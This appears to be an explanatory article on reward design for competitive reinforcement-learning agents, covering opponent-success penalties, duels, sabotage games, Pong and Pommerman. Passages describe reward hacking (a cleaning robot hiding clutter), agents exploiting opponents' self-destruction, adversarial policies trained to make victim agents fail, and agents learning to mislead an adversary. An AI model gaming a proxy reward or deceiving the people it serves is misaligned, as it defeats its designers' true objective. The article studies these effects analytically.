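# Rewarding learned agents for beating an opponent: what a penalty for the opponent's success does

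## What does it mean to penalise an opponent's success?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for what happened, and over many repetitions shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings higher scores. Engineers have used it to produce strong players of chess, Go and StarCraft II, and they also use it in simulations of air combat and of computer networks under attack. In these settings the program faces an opponent, so the designer has to decide whether the score should depend only on how well the program does or also on how well the opponent does. Many designers subtract points whenever the opponent succeeds.

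### Agents, rewards and opponents

The agent is the program that acts. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, now usually a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and outputs a probability for each available action. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end, such as a game of chess or a dogfight. During the episode the agent receives rewards, which are numbers that the designer's code computes from events in the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a home robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

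An agent is trained to maximise its return, which is the sum of its rewards over the whole episode. Most designers also discount later rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 after ten steps adds only about 0.35. Because the return covers the whole episode, an agent can learn to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. The reward doesn't identify the right action, so the agent has to try different actions and compare the results.

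A second agent complicates this, because the value of an action now depends on what the other agent does. One common approach is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponent improves as the agent does, so the agent continues to be challenged, but the strategy it needs to learn also keeps changing. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver of DeepMind recalls that the Go program AlphaGo Zero, over 40 days of playing itself, rediscovered the standard corner openings that human players had refined over thousands of years, then discarded some of them in favour of its own.

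The alternative is to train against a fixed opponent, one whose policy no longer changes. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), a paper on attacking trained agents, explains why this is easier. It starts from a two-player Markov game, in which each player's reward depends on the state of the game and on both players' actions. Once one player's policy is frozen, its behaviour becomes part of the environment, and the game becomes an ordinary single-agent problem. The learner still has to discover that behaviour by playing, since it cannot look inside the opponent's network. The resulting policy may generalise poorly, because its wins may depend on that opponent's particular weaknesses.

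### The reward formula

Most of the rewards that matter here fit one general form:

reward = own success − λ × opponent's success

The penalty weight, λ (lambda), is how much the opponent's success subtracts from the agent's reward relative to what the agent's own success adds. At λ = 0, the opponent's success is not part of the reward. At λ = 1, the agent receives its own score minus the opponent's, which is known as a relative reward. At λ = 2, each point the opponent scores subtracts twice as much as each point the agent scores adds. A larger λ does not always make the agent more aggressive, because in some games changing λ has no effect on the agent's behaviour.

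Economists arrived at the same expression by studying auctions. A bidder who is going to lose a contract may keep bidding to make the winner pay more. *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (2014) models such a bidder as maximising (1 − α) × own payoff − α × competitors' payoffs. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary self-interest, and setting it to 1 gives a purely malicious player whose only goal is to reduce everyone else's profit. Dividing by 1 − α gives the formula above with λ = α/(1 − α), so equal weights (α = ½) correspond to λ = 1, and λ grows without limit as α approaches 1. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019) uses a scale that runs the other way, with a "spite parameter" close to zero for the most spiteful bidder.

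Both papers call these bidders spiteful, which is a reasonable label for a formula. In the stricter sense, spite means wanting, for its own sake, to stop others from getting what they want. Training an agent with a reward function that penalises its opponent's success does not show that the agent has any such preference.

"Success" in the formula can mean the result of the whole episode or an event along the way. If it means the result, the agent gets a terminal reward, one that arrives only at the end. The usual scoring of chess, +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, is the formula with λ = 1. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) likewise uses +1000 for victory, −1000 for defeat and 0 otherwise. Events along the way include a hit, some damage, or a shorter distance to a target. In *Light Aircraft Game* (2025), a study of simulated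 dogfights, an agent gets 200 for shooting down an enemy and loses 200 when an enemy missile destroys it. Designers add such intermediate rewards because an agent learns very little from a single number at the end of a long fight.

λ seldom appears in the code under that name. *BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator for air combat beyond visual range, adds up separately weighted terms for missile outcomes, evasion, survival and the final win or loss, among other things, and the user can switch any term off by setting its weight to zero. The penalty weight is then what the agent loses when the opponent hits it divided by what it gains when it hits the opponent. If those values are −200 and +200, the ratio is 1. A penalty for the agent's own failure is not always a penalty for the opponent's success. For example, an aircraft can crash into the ground without being shot at, and *Light Aircraft Game* penalises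 dangerously low flight separately.

### A duel with four outcomes

Take two duellists, A and B, who each fire once at the same moment, and let "success" mean hitting the other. Four things can happen. Applying the formula to both players gives these rewards:

| Outcome | A's reward | B's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A hits | 1 | −λ | 1 − λ |
| Only B hits | −λ | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Both hit | 1 − λ | 1 − λ | 2 − 2λ |
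| Neither hits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's success is not the same thing as B's failure, because both duellists can succeed by hitting or fail by missing. The duel looks like a contest with a winner and a loser only when exactly one of them hits.

A game is zero-sum if the players' rewards always add up to zero. In this duel that holds only at λ = 1, where every entry in the last column is zero. At λ = 0 the sums are 1, 1, 2 and 0, so the duel is general-sum, meaning the total depends on how the players play. A constant-sum game is very close to a zero-sum one. Suppose a referee awards 1 point for a win, 0 for a loss, and half a point each when both hit or neither does, so that the points always total 1. Taking half a point off each player's score makes the game zero-sum, and because the deduction is the same whatever anybody does, it gives nobody a reason to play differently.

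A drawback of making the duel zero-sum (λ = 1) is that A earns 0 for both a double hit, which wounds both duellists, and a double miss, which leaves both unharmed.

Classical game theory mostly avoided the case in which both players succeed. Researchers at the RAND Corporation made the first extensive study of duels and other games of timing between 1948 and 1952, according to *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize* (2017), and most later extensions remained two-person constant-sum games. *Nonantagonistic noisy duels of discrete type with an arbitrary number of actions* (2007) describes the classical version as one in which the game stops as soon as one player succeeds and collects a profit equal to his opponent's loss, so only one player can score. In simulated combat, both sides can score because a missile already in the air can keep flying after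 the aircraft that launched it has gone down.

A different definition of success can change the game as much as a different λ. Kehagias (2023), in *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel*, analysed a duel in which two players stand still and may shoot in every turn, each with a fixed probability of killing the other. A player earns one unit for each turn in which he is alive, and nothing for a kill. Both players always shooting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Both never shooting is also an equilibrium, because a player whose opponent never shoots survives forever whether he shoots or not. Even a small penalty for the opponent's survival would remove this second equilibrium by making shooting the better choice.

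### Why a designer would include the penalty

In some tasks, such as chess, one player can win only if the other loses, so penalising the opponent's success just restates the rules. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) uses two-player zero-sum games in its experiments for roughly this reason, since the players' goals clearly conflict and each player's reward is the negative of the other's.

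In other cases the designer wants to protect something valuable, such as an aircraft or a database, and the opponent succeeds by damaging it. The cooperative air combat paper has a term of roughly this kind, a penalty that applies while a missile is approaching and is meant to teach the agent defensive manoeuvres. A designer with this aim does not care about the opponent's success in itself, and would not mind if the attacker left satisfied with something worthless.

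Sometimes the opponent's failure is the designer's whole aim, as in research on attacking trained agents. Researchers hold the policy of a trained agent, the victim, fixed and train a second agent, the attacker, to make it fail. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier attacks rewarded the attacker for its own gain in zero-sum games, and for its own gain minus the victim's reward in other games. The two rewards are equivalent in a zero-sum game, because the victim's reward is the negative of the attacker's, so subtracting it only doubles the attacker's score. Outside zero-sum games, an attacker can do well without the victim doing badly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, argued that the earlier attack relied heavily on the zero-sum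 assumption, and they changed the attacker's training goal for that reason.

Peng and colleagues dropped the reward for an agent's own success. Their attacking agents are bystanders with no stake in the victims' task and no access to the victims' rewards. They earn nothing if the victims complete their mission and a large reward if the victims do not. In a StarCraft II battle with eight marines on each side, these bystanders cut the victims' win rate from 95% to 8%. At a simulated road intersection, the drop was smaller, from 72% to 28%.

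These different reasons can lead to identical code. Someone who wants to protect A in the duel and someone who wants to sabotage B would both subtract a large amount whenever B hits. The motive matters when the code counts something the designer did not have in mind. Suppose the scoring program registers a hit when B's shot lands on a decoy. A loses a point under the rules of a contest, but a designer who wanted to protect A would have no reason to penalise the hit, because A is unharmed.

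### When the reward and the aim come apart

Researchers call the programmed reward the proxy reward. It can use only what the code can measure, such as hits, distances and a referee's verdict. The true objective is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, which the training process usually cannot measure directly.

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the proxy reward and the true objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking of outcomes. The relative reward fails this test for a designer who wants to keep A safe, because it scores a double hit the same as a double miss. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a taxonomy by Pan and colleagues that separates misweighting, ontological and scope errors. In the duel,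 too small a λ would be a misweighting error. Counting hits when the designer cares about injuries would be an ontological error, because the code measures the wrong thing. Ignoring everything after the first exchange of fire would be a scope error.

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward while failing the true objective. In an example from Dharna and colleagues, a cleaning robot that must minimise visible clutter might hide things in the wrong cabinets. Reward hacking is narrower than misspecification, because a flawed reward may do no harm if the agent never finds a way to exploit the flaw. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) credits this distinction to Skalse and colleagues. The survey reserves the term "reward hacking" for cases where optimising the proxy lowers performance on the true objective,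 whereas Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, applies it whenever the proxy greatly overrates some action in some state.

Skalse and colleagues also gave a formal test, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises: a proxy is hackable if it scores one policy strictly higher than another that is strictly better by the true objective. The duel can include such a pair of policies once A can choose how close to stand. Suppose fighting at close range produces a double hit 90% of the time and a clean hit by A the other 10%, while nobody is hit out of range. The relative reward averages 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 at close range and 0 out of range, so training favours the close fight. That is the right choice if the designer wants a duelling champion, but a designer who wanted A unharmed gets an agent that is shot in 90% of its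 episodes. With λ = 2, the close fight would average −0.8 and the agent would do better to stay away.

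## When does the penalty change what the agent does?

Raising λ can change the best policy when an agent can change its opponent's success without changing its own by an equal and opposite amount. This is possible in the close-range duel, where raising λ from 1 to 2 makes the agent keep its distance instead of fighting. It is impossible in Go under scoring rules that exclude draws, so the best policy there would be the same even at λ = 100.

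### Contests with a fixed total

Suppose the two successes always add up to 1, as they do in a game with one winner and no draws. The opponent's success is then 1 minus the agent's own, and the formula becomes:

reward = own success − λ × (1 − own success) = (1 + λ) × own success − λ

Multiplying every policy's score by the same positive number and then subtracting the same constant cannot change their order. Suppose one policy wins 70% of its games and another wins 60%. They average 0.7 and 0.6 at λ = 0, and −0.2 and −0.6 at λ = 3, so the first scores higher in both cases.

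This result determines which policy is best, but not whether training will find it. At λ = 3 the gap between the two policies is four times as wide, and many learning algorithms take bigger steps when rewards are bigger. Even a small penalty can upset training in ways the ranking of policies wouldn't predict. In *Search Self-play* (2025), one language model writes search questions and another tries to answer them. The question writer normally received 0 for a malformed question. When the researchers changed that to −0.1, which should have strengthened the incentive to write valid questions, the share of valid questions fell towards zero. They attributed this to the penalty pushing the writer away from its current policy before it had found a better one. This penalty was for the writer's own errors, not the other model's success, but any negative reward could have the same effect.

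The result can also fail under discounting, which shrinks the penalty for a loss the later it comes. At γ = 0.9, a loss worth −1 counts as only −0.005 after 50 steps. An agent that is bound to lose therefore has a reason to delay the loss when λ is positive, but not when λ = 0, because a loss is then worth 0 whenever it comes.

Draws matter more in practice. If neither side succeeds in a draw, a win is worth 1, a loss −λ and a draw 0. Adding λ to each reward and dividing by 1 + λ makes a loss worth 0 and a win worth 1 for every λ, so different values of λ can be compared. On this scale, a draw is worth λ/(1 + λ), which is 0 at λ = 0, 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.8 at λ = 4.

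When its chance of winning equals this same number, the agent should be indifferent between taking a draw and playing on until one side wins. With λ = 4, it should settle for a draw unless its chance of winning is above 80%. In a game that can only end in a win, a draw or a loss, the penalty has no other effect on the best policy, leaving discounting aside. A designer could get the same behaviour without a penalty by giving a reward of 1 for a win, 0.8 for a draw and 0 for a loss.

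The penalty's effect therefore depends on how the code scores a draw. If each side gets half a success, the total is again 1 and the draw stays at 0.5 for every λ. If both sides succeed, as in a double hit, the reward is 1 − λ, or 1/(1 + λ) on the same scale. That is 0.5 at λ = 1 but only 0.2 at λ = 4. A larger penalty therefore makes a stalemate where neither side succeeds more attractive and a double hit less attractive, although a tournament referee might record both as draws.

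### A duel with three policies

Suppose an agent can choose between three ways of fighting a duel against a fixed opponent. The hit rates below are invented:

| Policy | Agent hits | Opponent hits | Reward at λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −1.90 |
| Caution | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
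| Withdrawal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attacking earns 0.6 − 0.5λ and caution earns 0.2 − 0.05λ. The two are equal when 0.4 = 0.45λ, or λ ≈ 0.89. Caution earns more than withdrawal until λ reaches 4, where 0.2 = 0.05λ. So the agent should attack below about 0.89, fight cautiously from there up to 4, and stay out of the fight above 4. Changing λ between those two thresholds doesn't change the agent's best choice. A designer who tried only 1, 2 and 3 might conclude that the agent was insensitive to the penalty, even though it should withdraw at 5.

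For any set of policies, if the opponent doesn't adapt, raising λ never leads the best policy to allow the opponent more success, and it never increases the agent's own success. Suppose policy P is best at some λ and policy Q is best at a higher one. If Q let the opponent succeed more often than P did, Q would lose ground to P as λ rose. Since P was at least as good at the lower λ, Q could not be best at the higher one. So Q must allow the opponent no more success than P. If Q also brought the agent more success than P, it would already have beaten P at the lower λ.

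An agent may be able to reduce its opponent's success without reducing its own. If it can also choose an ambush that hits 60% of the time and gets the agent hit only 5% of the time, ambushing ties with attacking at λ = 0 and is the best choice for every λ between 0 and 12. If adding a penalty changes nothing, the agent may already have such a policy. The penalty matters when the agent has to give up some of its own success to reduce the opponent's, and how much it matters depends on how much the agent gives up for a given reduction.

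### When harming the opponent costs something

The easiest way to reduce the opponent's hits in the duel is to avoid the fight, but in other games the easiest way to reduce the opponent's success is to harm the opponent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A and B each start with 3 points and either can sabotage the other, which takes 1 point from the saboteur and 2 from the victim.

| Who sabotages | A's points | B's points | A's reward at λ = 1 |
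|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Only A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sabotage changes A's reward by −1 + 2λ whatever B does, so A's reward rises if λ exceeds 0.5. If both agents train with λ above 0.5, both learn to sabotage and end with nothing.

For λ between 0.5 and 1, the agents are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by sabotaging although both would do better if neither did. At λ = 0.75, for example, each receives a reward of 0.75 if they leave each other alone and 0 if both sabotage. At λ = 1, each receives 0 in either case, because 3 − 3 and 0 − 0 are both zero. Above 1, each receives a higher programmed reward when both sabotage than when they leave each other alone. At λ = 2, the rewards are 0 and −3 respectively.

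The saboteur's behaviour here fits the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton's definition of spite. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, give that definition as a willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more. They point out that the standard model of evolution, in which strategies spread according to their payoffs in the whole population, rules out such behaviour, and they propose a version in which selection acts on local outcomes instead.

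The loss of all six points is an extreme case of a more general pattern. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) varies the weight players put on other people's payoffs, from spite through selfishness to altruism. At stable equilibria, more altruism raises the players' combined payoff or leaves it unchanged. Altruists can do worse as a group than selfish or spiteful players, but only at unstable equilibria, where a small disturbance would move the players elsewhere. A larger λ for everyone moves the players towards spite, so it should not be expected to increase their combined payoff.

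### Why designers still choose λ = 1

Setting λ = 1 for both agents makes any two-player game zero-sum. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value. One player has a strategy, possibly randomized, that guarantees at least this value on average against any opponent, and the other has a strategy that keeps the first player's average from exceeding it. Self-play then has a well-defined target, a policy that no opponent can exploit. A general-sum game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, and a policy that does well in one may do badly against a partner who learned another.

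A zero-sum reward also simplifies the agent's model of its opponent. *Vairiational Stochastic Games* (2025) points out that an agent in a zero-sum game doesn't need to estimate its opponent's reward, because that reward is the negative of its own. The agent can predict the opponent's best policy by reversing the sign of its own estimates of how good each action is.

These benefits require both agents to have λ = 1. If only A receives the difference and B keeps its ordinary score, the rewards add up to A's score, so the game is not zero-sum. The theorem also applies to the programmed reward, not to the points scored. In the sabotage game at λ = 1, sabotage is the minimax strategy because it guarantees a reward of at least 0. A perfect learning algorithm would learn to sabotage, and the two agents would destroy all six points.

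Experiments with the video game Agar.io suggest that agents can miss cooperative strategies when they train only for themselves. Players control cells that grow by swallowing smaller ones, including each other's. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) varied the bonus for eating the other player and how far the two agents shared their rewards. With the original reward, agents first learned to hunt and only occasionally cooperated. When they shared their rewards fully, training reliably found a cooperative strategy. Full sharing is λ = −1 in the formula, because the other player's success counts as much as one's own.

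In a more aggressive version of the game, two established training methods found no cooperative strategy. The paper's own method, which first trained agents under many different reward weights and then fine-tuned the best of them, found a cooperative equilibrium with a significantly higher reward. Setting λ = 1 in a game like this would also remove the incentive to cooperate, because a joint gain could no longer increase the reward.

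### When relative standing earns more

Economists have found a class of games in which an agent's concern with its opponent increases the agent's own success, although the argument so far suggests that this concern reduces it.

In another example with invented numbers, two firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises, so the profit on each unit is 12 minus their combined output. A firm that maximises its own profit will produce less when its rival produces more. A firm with λ = 1 maximises its profit minus its rival's, and in this example its best output is 6 whatever the rival does.

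| | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise own profit | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Only firm 2 maximises the difference | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Both maximise the difference | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Firm 2 earns 18 instead of 16 by aiming at something other than its own profit. This doesn't contradict the result for fixed opponents, because the gain comes entirely from firm 1's reaction. If firm 1 had kept its output at 4, firm 2 would have earned only 12 by producing 6. But firm 1 expects firm 2 to produce more, so it cuts its own output to 3. If the penalty is raised further, to λ = 2, firm 2 produces 7.2 and firm 1 produces 2.4. Firm 2's profit then falls to 17.28 and firm 1's to 5.76.

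In *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (1997, final version 2000), Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi looked for general conditions under which players who care about relative standing earn more than players who don't. The players who care about standing value both their own payoff and its ratio to the average, which is not quite the same as subtracting the opponent's payoff. The games are symmetric, so no player starts with an advantage.

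In one class of games, a higher action by one player makes the other want to go higher too, as in price competition between similar products. With two players, the one who cares about standing earns strictly more than the other at any equilibrium where they act differently. If it earned less, it could copy the other's action and improve both its payoff and its standing, so the situation would not be an equilibrium.

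The output game above belongs to another class, where a higher action by one player makes the other want to go lower. The advantage holds there too, but only under further conditions, notably that the ordinary game has only one equilibrium. Koçkesen and colleagues show how the advantage can fail without that condition in a game of hawks and doves. Two players who yield get 10 each, two who fight get 1 each, and when one fights and the other yields they get 15 and 5. A player with some concern for standing can get stuck as the one who yields, since 5 is better than 1. This can happen when λ is below about 0.29. Above that, the player prefers to fight whatever the other does, and a self-interested rival yields. Two such players fight and get 1 each. Hehenkamp (2006), in *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games*, later showed that the advantage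 extends beyond these two classes, and applied the result to contests in which two players spend resources to win a prize.

The application closest to reward design is managers' pay. An owner who wants only profit can pay a manager partly for profit relative to a rival's. Koçkesen and colleagues prove that the owner will always put some weight on relative profit if the rival firm simply maximises profit and everyone knows the manager's contract. The owner is like a designer who gets more of the true objective by rewarding the agent for a proxy. This works because the rival knows about the contract and adapts to it, so it would not work against an opponent that ignores what the agent does. If both owners do it, both can end up worse off.

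Selection can favour the same behaviour even when rivals don't react. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) showed that the stable strategy in a finite population is "spiteful", meaning that a player acts both to raise its own payoff and to lower its competitors'. The effect grows stronger as the population shrinks. In the example with two firms, if firm 1 stays at 4 and firm 2 moves to 6, firm 1's profit falls from 16 to 8 and firm 2's falls from 16 to 12. Firm 2 earns less than before but more than firm 1, so a process that copies the more profitable firm will copy firm 2.

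In the sabotage game, the number of players determines whether sabotage puts a player ahead. A saboteur in a group of n players gives up 1 point and lowers the average of the others by 2/(n − 1). With two players, the other player loses 2 points, so the saboteur gets ahead. With eleven players, the average of the others falls by only 0.2, so the saboteur drops behind.

### The Pong experiment

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) came close to testing λ directly in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used Pong, an early video game in which two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball past each other. Each paddle had its own Deep Q-Network, a neural network that estimates from the screen image how much future reward each action will bring. Neither network had access to the other.

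The player who let the ball past always received −1. The player who scored received ρ (rho), which the researchers varied from +1, the normal competitive game, to −1, where both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out. For positive ρ, dividing the reward by ρ gives the formula used here with λ = 1/ρ, so lowering ρ from 1 to 0.25 raises λ from 1 to 4. At ρ = 0, only the penalty remains. When ρ is negative, players also lose reward for scoring, so no positive λ matches that case.

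After a point, the player who scored has to press a button to serve. Refusing to serve works like a draw, because nobody gains or loses while the ball is out of play. By the earlier calculation, serving is worthwhile only if the server's chance of winning the rally is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% at ρ = 1, 67% at ρ = 0.5 and 80% at ρ = 0.25. Between two equally good players, a rally is worth (ρ − 1)/2 to each on average, so they should stop serving whenever ρ is below 1.

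Tampuu and colleagues trained the agents for 50 rounds of 250,000 time steps at each setting and then recorded ten games, with these averages:

| ρ | λ | Frames before serving | Paddle hits per rally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 114 | 7.2 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 129 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 148 | 6.9 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 276 | 4.5 |
| 0 | no finite value | 408 | 4.3 |
| −0.5 | none | 433 | 6.2 |
| −1 | none | 393 | 655 |

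The serving times change in the predicted direction. The 408 frames are what one would expect from agents that never choose to serve, because the program replaced 1% of their actions with random ones during the test games. One in four random actions presses the serve button, so an accidental serve happens about once every 400 frames. At ρ = 0 and below, the agents had learned not to serve.

The change is much more gradual than the calculation implies, though. At ρ = 0.5 a rally between equals is worth −0.25, yet the agents still served after 148 frames. One possible reason is that they overestimated their future reward, which is a known fault of the algorithm. Tampuu and colleagues found that in the competitive game both agents usually predicted a future reward of about 0.5, when the realistic figure for two equal players is about 0. An error of that size would be enough to make the agents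 predict a gain from a slightly losing rally, and the researchers expected that more accurate estimates might lead to cooperative behaviour at higher values of ρ.

Rallies last around seven hits when ρ is 0.5 or more and just over four at ρ = 0.25 and ρ = 0, then lengthen again as ρ falls below 0. At ρ = −0.75 they jump into the hundreds, because the agents sometimes find a way of passing the ball back and forth along the edge of the screen almost indefinitely. The number of bounces off the walls, a rough sign of angled attacking shots, is highest at ρ = 0.25. The agent trained at that value is hard to describe as more or less aggressive than the one trained at ρ = 1, because it was slower to start a rally but played more sharply angled shots once the rally began.

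The experiment covers one game and one simple learning method, in which each agent treats the other as part of its surroundings. The serving times at ρ = 1, 0.75 and 0.5 overlap, with spreads of about 40 frames, so only the rise at 0.25 is clear. Those spreads measure variation between ten test games, so they don't show how much the results would differ if the researchers trained new agents. The researchers changed both agents' rewards together, so the experiment doesn't show what a heavily penalised agent would do against an ordinary one.

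Two more recent experiments support the general point that reward weights can change what agents learn, though neither tests a penalty on an opponent's success. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) compares weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on fairness in a game where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. The outcomes ranged from unequal splits to identical rewards for both players. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that are partly partners and partly rivals, varies how much each agent's reward includes its partner's. This can change which learning algorithm performs best, so a ranking of algorithms at one setting may not hold at another.

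A tennis simulation is closer to the duel. The agents in *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025) received −1 for losing, and their attacking shots were riskier than their defensive ones. They settled into defensive play, which won a high share of matches but did not look like real tennis. The paper attributes this to the penalty combined with the uneven risk, which creates the same trade-off between attack and caution as in the duel. But the evidence comes from a single penalty value, so it can't show how much of the caution the penalty caused.

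### Bomb avoidance in Pommerman

The same question of cause arises in Pommerman, where researchers have some evidence to answer it. Pommerman is a research version of the video game Bomberman, in which four agents start in the corners of an 11 × 11 board and try to blow each other up. An agent can move, stand still or lay a bomb, which explodes ten steps later and kills anyone within reach, including the agent that laid it. Bombs are the only way to clear the wooden walls that separate the agents at the start. If both sides still have a survivor after 800 steps, the game is a draw.

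Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues (2018), who introduced the game in *Pommerman*, warned that agents can get stuck never laying bombs. This keeps them from blowing themselves up but leaves them unable to attack. Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019), in *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS*, say that standard algorithms commonly learn this behavior. *Automated Gaming Pommerman* (2019) reports an independent case, in which an agent trained with a Deep Q-Network hid in corners or between walls and neither explored nor laid bombs.

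The reward seems to explain this well. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so λ = 1 and a draw is halfway between a loss and a win. An agent that has not yet learned to use bombs has almost no chance of winning with them and a good chance of dying, but if it hides it may survive to a draw. If a loss scored 0, the same as a draw, a beginner would do no worse by experimenting with bombs than by hiding.

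But a rival explanation is that agents rarely discover how to use a bomb safely. Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how often an agent that moves at random after laying a bomb will be caught in its own explosion. The chance was about 40% from typical starting positions and 16% on an empty board, the best case. In the worst case, a narrow corridor, only one of the roughly two million possible sequences of nine moves leads to safety. An agent may need to lay eight bombs to reach its enemies, and at a 40% risk each time, its chance of surviving all eight is 0.6⁸, or less than 2%.

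They then tested this by giving the agent a module that removes moves certain to lead to its death. The opponents stood still, so the agent only had to clear a path, lay bombs beside them and get away. The agent learned the task with the module but never won without it, even after five days of training. The final networks, which had trained only against motionless opponents, won about 70% of team games against SimpleAgent, the hand-written program supplied with the game.

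The penalty for losing was the same in both conditions, so it cannot by itself have prevented the agents from learning to use bombs. The module let agents find a policy similar to the ambush in the duel, so they no longer had to choose between attacking and staying alive. The penalty may still have made hiding more attractive to agents without the module. Testing this would require varying only the penalty, which these experiments didn't do.

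*Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (2024) describes a later, more direct attempt to encourage the use of bombs. The agent got an extra reward for exploring, with a weight that depended on how well the agent was doing. When it met harder opponents and its results got worse, the weight rose, which pushed it to collect items and lay more bombs.

An agent can also win without ever laying a bomb, because its opponents sometimes kill themselves and the game credits the survivor with a victory whoever was responsible. *Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) calls such rewards deceptive because they reinforce whatever the winner happened to be doing. The paper describes an agent team that came second among the learning entries in a 2018 competition, and that team's own step-by-step reward had the same weakness. It gave 0.5 for an enemy's death without checking whose bomb had caused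 it, which the original game doesn't report.

Team games make the problem worse. An agent that kills one enemy and then blows itself up shares the reward if its teammate kills the other, and so does an agent that hides while its teammate kills both.

Some agents learned to bring these accidents about. Gao and colleagues report in the *Skynet* paper that it is not difficult to train an agent that lays no bombs and wins by standing diagonally next to SimpleAgent, which then gets trapped beside its own bomb. *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* (2018) describes agents that lured opponents into dying by their own bombs, and others that kicked an opponent's bomb back towards it. These agents at least contributed to the opponent's death, but a reward for surviving alone can't distinguish that from luck.

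How passive an agent can safely be therefore depends on its opponent. In *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent roamed the board to hunt opponents that could not leave their corner, but was more conservative against SimpleAgent, which would come to it.

The *Skynet* researchers used this dependence to remove the false credit in training. They trained their agents against opponents that moved but never laid bombs, and so could not kill themselves. The agents had won about 70% of their games against motionless opponents, but they never reached 20% against these. Almost all the other games ended in draws worth 0, which slowed learning. Gao and colleagues also modified SimpleAgent to lay a bomb only when the bomb was certain to kill. Their finished agent won about 70% of its games against the original SimpleAgent team and about 10% against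 the modified one.

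## What do agents learn to do to their opponents?

The Pommerman agents learned, without being taught to, to stand where SimpleAgent would trap itself beside its own bomb. A reward for the opponent's failure doesn't specify how the opponent should fail, so researchers have to train agents and watch what they do. Agents have learned to mislead their opponents, lock away objects the opponents needed, and steer them into situations they handle badly. The results depend heavily on whether the opponent is also learning, because an opponent that learns can stop falling for a trick.

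### Misleading an opponent

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, studied a task called physical deception. Two agents and an adversary move around a flat area with two landmarks, one of which is the target. The agents know which one it is. The adversary earns more the closer it gets to the target, but it can see only where the landmarks and the agents are, so it has to infer the target from how the agents move. According to the Farama Foundation's *Simple Adversary*, the manual page for the current version of the task, the agents earn:

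reward = adversary's distance to the target − nearest agent's distance to the target

If success means being close to the target, this is the relative reward with λ = 1. Only the nearest agent's distance counts, so once one agent is on the target, the other can go anywhere without lowering the reward.

Suppose the landmarks are one unit apart and one agent is already on the target:

| What happens | Adversary's average distance | Reward with the penalty | Reward without it |
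|---|---|---|---|
| The adversary follows an agent to the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agents cover both landmarks and the adversary guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Without the penalty, the agents have no reason to send anyone to the other landmark, the decoy. The penalty makes covering the decoy worth 0.5. Because covering it doesn't reduce the agents' own reward, even a small penalty should make it the best choice, as with the ambush in the duel.

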